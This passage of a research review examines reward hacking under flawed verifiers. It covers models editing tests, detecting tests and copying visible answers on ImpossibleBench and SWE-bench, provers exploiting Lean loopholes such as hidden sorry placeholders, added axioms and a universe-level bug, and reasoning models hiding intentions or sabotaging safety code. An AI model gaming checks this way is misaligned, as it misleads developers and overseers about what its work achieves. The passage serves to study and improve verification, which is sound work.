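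Khalifa and colleagues next gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with some tests visible and the rest hidden. They used another language model to judge which programs passed the visible tests by exploiting them. Training that rewarded a checker loophole had raised the rate of such exploitation from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judging model's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain. On these problems the models typically copied answers from the visible tests instead of rewriting the tests.

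Larger models have shown related behaviour. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a reasoning model first hacked coding tasks openly and later, under more optimisation pressure, wrote reasoning that hid its intentions. Khalifa and colleagues also describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code.

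It is unclear whether exploiting weak tests also leads to wider misbehaviour. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts and showed no sign of tampering. Zhang suggests that wider misbehaviour depends on the model's actions being recognisable as cheating, which these mistakes were not, but did not test this.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Honest solutions existed in all of these experiments, even if a model could not always find them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed them by changing the tests to contradict the task. One version altered the expected result of a single test, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers told the models to follow the task description where it conflicted with the tests and not to modify the tests. Every pass therefore counts as cheating, and the ideal score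 is zero.

They applied these changes to two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained programming problems, while SWE-bench asks a model to fix a reported fault in a real software project with many files. With one altered result per task, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of LiveCodeBench tasks and 76% of SWE-bench tasks. With contradictory tests on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. All three models date from 2025. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

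The Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including interfering with how the tests compared results and writing code that behaved differently when it detected a test. Making the tests read-only prevented the editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also worsened performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

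The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones that told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. o3's rate fell less, from above 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked the model both to follow the description and to pass every test, so a model that prioritized the tests may have misjudged what the user wanted more than it tried to deceive anyone. This explanation works less well for SWE-bench, where GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks under strict instructions.

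Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. But letting models see which tests had failed and try again raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on the ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

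Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, whereas Helff and colleagues found more shortcuts on harder puzzles. These results are compatible because a model can usually find the rule in an easy train puzzle without a shortcut, but it can't pass an impossible task honestly, however easy the original was. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that even cheating on a hard software task may require the model to understand more of the code.

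ImpossibleBench measures the behavior of finished models, so it does not show how they learned that behavior. But its tasks show the worst case for a training reward, where a test rejects every correct program and only wrong programs can receive any reward.

### Tests that reject correct programs

This problem also occurs unintentionally in widely used benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faults serious enough for the tests to reject working solutions.

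In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct program need not have. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

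The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not examine. A sample of failures is also poorly suited to finding weak tests, because a wrong program that passes is counted as a success. According to Zhang, Rajan (2026) audited tasks from SWE-bench Verified and another collection for weak tests, and found that 25% to 28.5% of them accepted at least one wrong solution.

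A test that rejects most correct solutions may still pass some programs for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Hiding the tests does not prevent this, because a model can recall the project's history without seeing them.

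OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. As before, some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so even careful reviewers may disagree about how much a test suite misses.

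Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound task. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. A copied fix may work perfectly, so stricter tests of the program would not catch it, but it is little evidence that the model could have written the fix itself.

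## What proof checkers guarantee and what they miss

A test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour, whereas a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs mechanically, and developers now train language models to write proofs for one called Lean. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two such models with reinforcement learning, giving each attempted proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

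### A statement, a proof term and a kernel

A user of Lean first writes a formal statement. Lean then needs a proof term, an expression that records exactly how the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. This short theorem swaps the two halves of an "and":

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Here `p` and `q` stand for any two propositions, and `h` is a proof of "p and q". The conclusion, "q and p", comes just before the `:=`, and the proof term comes after it. The term pairs the second half of `h`, which proves q, with the first half, which proves p, in that order. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that each part has the type its position requires. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, because `h.1` proves p where the conclusion needs a proof of q.

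The proof terms of serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so people and models write tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to build the term. Tactics are complicated programs and may contain mistakes, but these normally do no harm, because Lean passes the finished term to its kernel, a small program that checks every step using only the basic rules of the logic. A user has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or the model that chose them.

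If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof of the statement φ from a set of axioms A, then

A ⊢ φ,

which means that φ follows from A. Most of Lean's mathematical library rests on three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice.

This guarantee brings Lean's acceptance of a proof closer to an index signal than any other common verifiable reward.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, object to the common view that this makes collections of Lean problems "self-verifying". The kernel does not check whether φ expresses the intended problem or whether the axioms in A are acceptable. It also does not control how other software reads and reports its result.

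### When the formal statement misses the problem

In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, because subtraction has to return a natural number. If a problem asks for a proof that x − y ≥ 0 under some complicated condition, and the translator declares x and y to be natural numbers, the inequality always holds and the condition no longer matters. The same convention can make a true claim false. For integers, x − y + y always equals x, but for Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Division can cause similar errors, because Lean sets 2/0 to 0.

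A misplaced bracket is enough to make a statement unprovable. Ren and colleagues corrected a problem in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school and competition problems, that says the first n odd numbers add up to n². The formal version had placed the "+ 1" outside the sum:

(Σ 2k) + 1 = n², with k running from 0 to n − 1.

For n = 2, the left side is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and the right side is 4, so no prover could have solved the problem as it was stated.

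Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. No natural number is less than 0, so Lean accepts this proof:

```lean
theorem anything (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The theorem shows only that 2 + 2 = 5 would follow if some natural number were negative. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a less obvious case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The formal version of one problem was supposed to make N the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no smaller natural number be a period. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0. No positive N could meet the requirement, so a prover could settle the problem without doing any combinatorics.

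Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, also solved an easier problem than the one intended. It found a valid proof of a formal version of Problem 124, one of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the formal version was weaker than Erdős's question, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the proof turned out to be trivial.

Deciding whether a translation is faithful takes mathematical judgement, and auditors can get it wrong too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the formal version of a textbook exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, which they call essential. The exercise is to show that some subspace meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Given the axiom of choice, such a subspace exists in any dimension, so the formal version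 is more general than the textbook's and still true.

These mistakes affect training differently. If a statement is too weak or its hypotheses contradict each other, the policy earns the full reward for proving something of little value, which is an accepted error. If a statement is false, the policy can earn a reward only by getting around the checker, as with the impossible tests that Zhong and colleagues wrote for programming tasks.

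### How often translation goes wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 statements including duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the software certified a fault, for example by finding numbers that disprove the statement.

| Collection | Problems | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 141 |
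| ProverBench | 325 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected version | 371 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 0 to 13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 |

ProverBench, which Ren and colleagues released with their provers, accounts for more than half of the certified faults. In 199 cases, the problem file used an axiom or placeholder in a way that the audit classed as unsound. Certified faults were much rarer elsewhere, but these checks detect only mechanical faults. They do not test whether a provable statement has the intended meaning, so the true number of mistranslations may be much higher. The other warnings cannot be used to estimate how much higher, since many concern a subtraction or division that may be harmless.

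Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand to see how faults affect scores. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had solved none of the originals but solved 3 of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B went from none to 2. But when people repaired ProofNet statements that were weaker than the original exercises, the provers' pass rates fell. A collection with both kinds of fault may therefore give a plausible average score while many of its individual results are misleading.

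Language models now do much of the translation themselves. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan on a prover of that name, compares how well different models translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Each model had eight attempts per problem. An attempt succeeded if Lean could read the statement and a language model judged that it matched the original. These are some of the results for PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition:

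| Translator | Problems with at least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 59.3% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.5% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover with feedback from tools | 98.1% |

Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give the error rate of a single translation. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. If p were the same for every problem, a p of 29% would be enough to reach 93.5%. If Claude Opus 4.5 instead translated some problems correctly every time and the others never, its success rate per attempt would be 93.5%. The result is compatible with any success rate per attempt between these two.

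The figures also depend on the model that judged the translations. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two language models as judges on 92 problems with known faults, using their own prompts. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. Both models detected missing conditions much more reliably than distorted hypotheses or conclusions. A judge with GPT-5.2's error rates would reject many good translations and still accept some bad ones.

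LongCat's developers use a model as a judge to filter statements for training, and they replaced some official benchmark statements that they found inconsistent with their own model's translations. A program checks the proofs, but a learned model still helps determine which statements are to be proved, even though verifiable rewards were meant to replace learned judges.

### Placeholders and added axioms

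Lean provides the placeholder `sorry` for postponing a difficult step in a proof. It completes any step, but Lean prints a warning and records that the result depends on `sorryAx`, a special axiom from which anything follows. A verifier that accepted `sorry` would reward an empty proof of any theorem, so verifiers usually search for it and reject any proof that contains it.

This search can miss a placeholder that the problem file already contains. Many collections publish each problem as a theorem whose proof is `sorry`, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that later code can then cite the theorem as if someone had proved it. In this sketch, `hard_claim` stands for any difficult statement:

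```lean
theorem problem (n : ℕ) : hard_claim n := sorry
theorem answer (n : ℕ) : hard_claim n := problem n
```

If the verifier searches only the second line, which the policy wrote, it finds no `sorry`. The command `#print axioms answer` would show that `answer` depends on `sorryAx`, because Lean traces a result back through everything it uses.

A prover can also assume what it needs by declaring an axiom. LongCat's developers report having to guard against axioms their model created and proofs of altered theorems. In a typical setup, the model returns a complete file, including the theorem statement. If the task is to show that ab ≤ n and the file proves that ab ≤ n² instead, the kernel correctly certifies the easier theorem. The developers therefore compare the structure of the submitted statement with the original and reject proofs that change the statement.

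Some Lean tactics produce proofs that rely on more than the kernel. `native_decide` proves that a calculation has a certain result by compiling it, running it and adding the outcome as an axiom, so the proof is only as reliable as Lean's entire compiler. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, known bugs in compiled code have produced proofs of `False`, from which any statement follows.

### A prover that exploited a bug in Lean

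DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B benefited from a fault in the software around the kernel. Ren and colleagues reported a surprising success in the original version of their paper, from April 2025, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". The larger prover, with 671 billion parameters, had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 that the larger one had not, raising the total to 62. Ren and colleagues attributed these successes to the smaller model's frequent use of cardinals, numbers that measure the size of sets.

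They printed two of its proofs as examples. One is about an n × n grid in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to 0. The task is to prove that if a block of a rows and b columns contains only 1s, then ab ≤ n. The proof turns ab and n into cardinals and back. The step in between is the whole problem in a new notation, and the proof uses the command `apply?` for it.

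The `apply?` command helps human users search Lean's library for theorems that might help, and leaves a placeholder if none of its suggestions completes the proof. The printed proof also never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal, and the claim is false without this condition. For example, in a two-by-two grid of 1s, the block can be the entire grid, so ab = 4 and n = 2. The other printed proof also relies on `apply?` for its central step.

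Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace the problem to a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. Lean uses labels called universe levels to keep very large collections apart. When the placeholder left by `apply?` coincided with a mismatch of these levels, the usual warning about `sorry` did not appear. Lean seemed to report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal check. Cardinals in Lean carry universe levels, so the apparent skill with cardinals was probably a way of triggering the bug. Like a program that prints "ALL TESTS PASSED", these proofs used a loophole in the checker and did not require any mistake in the kernel's rules.

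The audit found at least three affected proofs, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench problems. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) says that Ren and colleagues themselves reported that the 7-billion-parameter model had exploited the bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. It is unclear how many of the 13 additional solutions depended on the bug.

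Vamshi and Yang found more such proofs when they ran the prover on PutnamBench again. They listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled and removed the proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, all of which had passed the standard search for `sorry`. The audit covered proofs from two methods, one that samples complete proofs independently and one that explores a tree of proof plans.

| Attempts per problem | Proofs removed, independent sampling | Proofs removed, tree search |
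|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

These numbers are large for such a difficult collection. Ren and colleagues had reported that the same model solved only 10 to 15 problems with 128 attempts at each, depending on how they prompted it, although the two evaluations differ in other ways.

Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to tree search, but it might plausibly find more exploits. Their search scores a plan partly by how many of its proofs compile and returns more often to plans with high scores, so a plan that leads to the bug would receive more attempts.

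Ammanamanchi and colleagues show that one prover repeatedly exploited one loophole. This evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". It also does not show how the model learned to exploit the loophole. Ren and colleagues did add Lean-verified proofs to the training data, so any exploit that Lean accepted at that stage would have become an example to imitate.

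The fix doesn't protect researchers who use older versions of Lean. Vamshi and Yang evaluated provers with Lean 4.15.0, which is newer than the version DeepSeek used (4.9.0) but older than the fix. LongCat's developers also used version 4.15. Researchers have good reason to keep an old version, because Lean and its library change quickly and old problem files may stop working or change meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend stating which version a collection was written for, so that others can reproduce the results, and using patched versions. These recommendations conflict when the stated version contains a bug.

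The Lean community has released a stricter evaluator called comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects tactics such as `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider it an important step but warn that it misses some failures of this kind, including the `apply?` bug.

### What human readers still have to judge

Without a formal proof, experts have to check the whole argument. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and said they were hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company announced solutions, with Lean proofs, to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the mathematical arguments, while the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise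 the proofs, and takes responsibility for their correctness.

Searching proof files for `sorry` is not enough to show that every step was verified, because the exploits that Vamshi and Yang found had passed the same kind of search. Quartz (2026) nevertheless reported that OpenAI's proofs were fully verified because the accompanying files contained no `sorry`. This is no evidence against the proofs themselves. Since OpenAI published the files, anyone can compile them with a patched version of Lean and list the axioms behind each theorem.

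OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, many of them with Lean proofs, so the checking that Lean leaves to people must now be done for many proofs. If a proof compiles in a patched version of Lean and depends only on standard axioms, a reader has little reason to check its individual steps. The reader still has to compare the formal statement, including every definition it uses, with the theorem the manuscript claims to prove. This may be easy for a claim about whole numbers, but a statement in a specialised field can depend on long chains of definitions, any of which might differ from the usual mathematical meaning.

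If all 722 manuscripts had formal statements and an expert needed an hour to examine each statement, the work would take about 18 weeks at 40 hours a week. For manuscripts without a Lean proof, experts would also have to check the argument. A formal proof doesn't show whether a result is new or important, or whether the manuscript explains the argument well enough for other mathematicians to learn from it.

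## How training exploits a flawed check

Training with a flawed verifier does not always lead to widespread hacking. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests, errors remained a nearly constant share of the rewarded programs, but hacks came to dominate in two of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained.

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when accepted errors gain ground. They divide the possible responses into correct ones, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected ones. If p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H that of a hack, the verifier accepts a response with probability p = p_G + p_H. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks:

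q = p_H/p.

The two policies in the earlier example earned the same reward, with accepted errors of 5% and 20%. Their hacked shares are 20% and 80%.

To simplify the mathematics, Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct response, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, acceptance never falls, but the hacked share can rise or fall.

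### One correct response, one hack, one rejected response

Suppose a policy has only three possible responses to a prompt: a correct one, a hack and a rejected one. Each has a number called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Training raises the logit of the correct response at the rate p_G(1 − p) and that of the hack at the rate p_H(1 − p), where p_G and p_H are the probabilities of the two responses and p is their sum. Each rate is proportional to the response's probability because training reinforces a response only when the policy samples it.

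The log-odds of hack to correct, log(p_H/p_G), equal the difference between the two logits. They therefore change at the rate

(1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

The verifier rewards both responses equally, so whichever starts out more probable pulls ahead. If the hack starts at 6% and the correct response at 3%, the equations give these values as training proceeds:

| Accepted in total | Hack | Correct response | Hacked share |
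|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6% | 3% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 79% |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| 99% | 96% | 3% | 97% |

If the correct response starts at 6% and the hack at 3%, the two columns swap, and the policy ends up correct 96% of the time. The average reward follows exactly the same curve in both runs, so a developer could not use it to tell them apart.

The hack only has to start out more common than the correct response. If the hack started at 0.06% and the correct response at 0.03%, the hack would win by an even larger margin, though training would take longer to have a noticeable effect. A very rare hack can therefore become the dominant response on a hard task, where correct responses are even rarer.

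*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives the same rule for any two accepted responses to a prompt. The rule compares individual responses, which matters when a prompt has many correct ones. If ten correct programs each have a probability of 1% and one hack has 2%, training raises the hack's probability relative to each program's, although the correct programs are together five times as likely as the hack.

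Li and colleagues contrast this with an ideal case, in which training exactly maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The resulting policy would keep the original ratio between the probabilities of any two accepted responses, so a hack that began with 67% of the accepted probability would still have 67% after training. Training in small gradient steps, often with little or no penalty, may produce a different share.

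### Hack bias and leakage

A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from shared parameters rather than having a separate logit for each one. An update that favours one response therefore changes the probabilities of many others, and the simple rule no longer holds.

Moya and colleagues' general condition describes each group of responses by the direction in which a change of parameters raises the log-probability of the group fastest. They write s_G for this direction for correct responses, s_H for hacks and s_N for rejected responses. The log-odds of hack to correct then change at the rate

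p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²],

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖ ‖² for squared length. The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in the square brackets is positive.

The second term is the hack bias. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, and this contribution favours hacks over correct responses. The hack bias is never negative, and it increases with that share as long as the directions stay the same, so an increase in hacks can lead to further increases.

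Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. In the median task, most rejected programs might fail because they do not sort the list. An update that teaches the policy to sort could then help the middle-entry program even more than the correct one, because the middle-entry program requires little besides sorting.

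In the example with three responses, the leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so their sum is positive only when q exceeds one half. This is the rule that the more probable response wins. In other models the threshold can lie anywhere. The hacked share grows from any starting size if the leakage is positive, and never grows if the leakage is negative enough.

A rare hack can spread even when leakage is zero. Suppose a policy can only choose between a hack that always passes and an honest attempt that succeeds 30% of the time, and that training cannot improve the honest attempts. Making honest attempts more likely raises correct and rejected responses in the same proportion, so s_G equals s_N and the leakage is zero. Only the hack bias remains, and the hack becomes more likely even if the policy initially chooses it 1% of the time. Unlike in the three-response example, the policy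 cannot select the correct response directly. It can only select a method, and the hack receives a higher average reward because honest attempts usually fail.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

A growing hacked share does not always mean that correctness is falling, because the policy may be getting more responses of both kinds accepted. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). With a dot over a letter for its rate of change, correctness falls when

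pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ.

The left side is how much correct responses lose as hacks take a larger share of the accepted responses, and the right side is how much they gain as acceptance rises. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment during training.

At the start of the run shown in the table, rising acceptance adds about 0.0035 to the share of correct responses per unit of training time, while the shift towards hacks subtracts 0.0005. The share peaks at about 11%, when the verifier accepts roughly two thirds of responses. By the time it accepts 90%, the gain has shrunk to 0.0014 and the loss has grown to 0.0057.

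Moya and colleagues found the same turning point in simulations where a policy makes one choice per situation. With an initial hacked share of 50%, correctness fell throughout training. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 10%, it rose throughout training. The 30% run also shows that hacks can become more common even when they start as a minority of accepted responses.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. The model first imitated a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected ones. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying a hint is much easier than applying the rules, so the experiment shows how far correctness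 can fall in an unfavourable setting, not how often this happens in practice.

### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Li and colleagues studied this effect in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with 101,706 parameters learned to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. The verifier always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each prompt, but the researchers varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64.

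Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of the answers to each prompt exploited the flawed check. Training lowered this share to 2.5% when the check accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, but raised it to 16.0% when the check accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 prompts. True accuracy ended at 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. When Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the transformer, the number of prompts with the same accepted wrong answer no longer made a difference.

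A simplified calculation explains the pattern. Suppose that a fraction u of prompts accept a certain wrong answer and that the policy passes with probability V on every prompt. The wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If the model gives it equally often everywhere, its average advantage is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Training therefore makes a wrong answer more likely only if the check accepts it on a larger fraction of prompts than the policy's pass rate. If the check accepts the answer on a quarter of prompts, the answer would become less likely once the policy passed more than a quarter of the time. In the actual model, prompts where the model often gives the wrong answer count for more. A wrong answer accepted on few prompts can therefore survive if the model rarely gives it on other prompts.

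The hacked share ended higher with a common wrong answer than without one at every learning rate for which training remained stable, but it did not always rise above its starting level. In the main experiment, when the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 prompts, the share ended between 2% and 56% across ten runs, with a median of 11%, which was below the starting level. At the next higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. With GRPO's usual random sampling, the average rise was 66 points.

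Two repairs to a verifier can remove the same number of accepted errors but differ in how much they help. Li and colleagues trained a model with a verifier that accepted two kinds of wrong answer, one common to all prompts and others scattered across them, and then removed one kind or the other. Removing the common answer left accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones at one learning rate, and 38 points higher at another.

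Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier experiments disagree. The gaps in Zhang's test suites differed from task to task, whereas rewriting the test file works on every problem in Khalifa and colleagues' game. Li and colleagues did not test this hypothesis on the models in those experiments. They also planted the wrong answers themselves, and every shared error was an identical two-digit string. The results may differ for a shared habit, such as copying visible answers into a program.

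### Rewarding a verdict that nobody has verified

Training can also reinforce an accepted error through prompts on which the same answer is right. Bottman and Oblomkov leave this out of their simple comparison between pr, the average reward for an honest attempt, and b, the reward for a bluff. Half of the programs that their code models trained on were correct, and rewarding the unchecked verdict "correct" on those programs makes a model more likely to give it on buggy ones too.

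Their fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the correct programs, which is strong at first and fades once the model reliably recognises them. A run with pr/b just above 1 should therefore become less honest before it recovers.

On the logic puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model's honesty at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. Honesty fell much further on code. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models came to flag almost no buggy programs, and they were still recovering when training ended. In a single run without correct programs, one of them flagged 92% of buggy programs after ten steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. By step 30, however, it also flagged every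 correct program as buggy.

At ratios below 1, the unchecked verdict earns more reward at the start, so honest attempts become rarer. They can still become common again if training raises the success rate of the remaining attempts quickly enough. On the easier puzzles, all four runs at a ratio of 0.95 recovered this way, but only one of two did at 0.93 and neither of two did at 0.80. For an unrecognised hack that always passes, b and r are both 1, so the ratio is p and can never exceed 1. The success rate of honest attempts must then become nearly perfect before the hack replaces them.

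A model that has already improved can withstand a lower ratio. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the puzzle model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps and then cut the ratio to 0.95. It stayed between 89% and 99% honest, whereas models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

Raising the reward for honesty does not always help, because rewards can bias a model toward either verdict. Before training, the two code models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs. After 100 training steps at a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, because the reward for finding bugs had taught them to report bugs in programs that had none.

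### Overrating and underrating

Moya and colleagues and Li and colleagues consider only verifiers that accept too much. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares errors in both directions, which required a task whose true score can be computed exactly. The task uses access rules that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's level of authorisation. A program can check all 124,416 combinations of features to determine which features a decision depends on. The model had to explain a decision by citing these features, and lost points for omitting necessary ones or adding irrelevant ones.

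They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score, and again with each of seven degraded versions of it. The exact verifier scored every response in all the runs, whatever the training reward was. The model's true score, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.73 before reinforcement learning. These are some of the scores afterwards, with two values where the researchers ran two seeds:

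| Verifier used for training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Works from rules with one rule missing | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 5% | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.71 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.67 and 0.64 |

When trained with the verifier that ignored irrelevant features, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, it went from citing about five features to almost nine, often when three would have been enough. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every response the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier with the missing rule often gave the wrong score but usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and it did no measurable harm.

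Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and u, the fraction of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed. They compared the product su with the damage, meaning how far the true score ended below that of the exactly trained model. The damage was about 1.81su for verifiers that overrated explanations on average and about 0.77su for those that underrated them. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, this gives about 0.18 and 0.08, respectively.

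The damage from overrating was about 2.3 times as steep as the damage from underrating (uncertainty interval 1.7 to 7.3). Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that an overrating verifier rewards something the policy can do more of, such as citing extra features, while an underrating one mainly withholds reward from good responses. When they repeated the experiments with different software and hardware, the ratio was 3.2, but the interval was wider (1.0 to 10.5). The verifier that ignored irrelevant features caused damage of 0.02 to 0.10 in the repeats, compared with 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the asymmetry better than its size.

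### Random noise and systematic error

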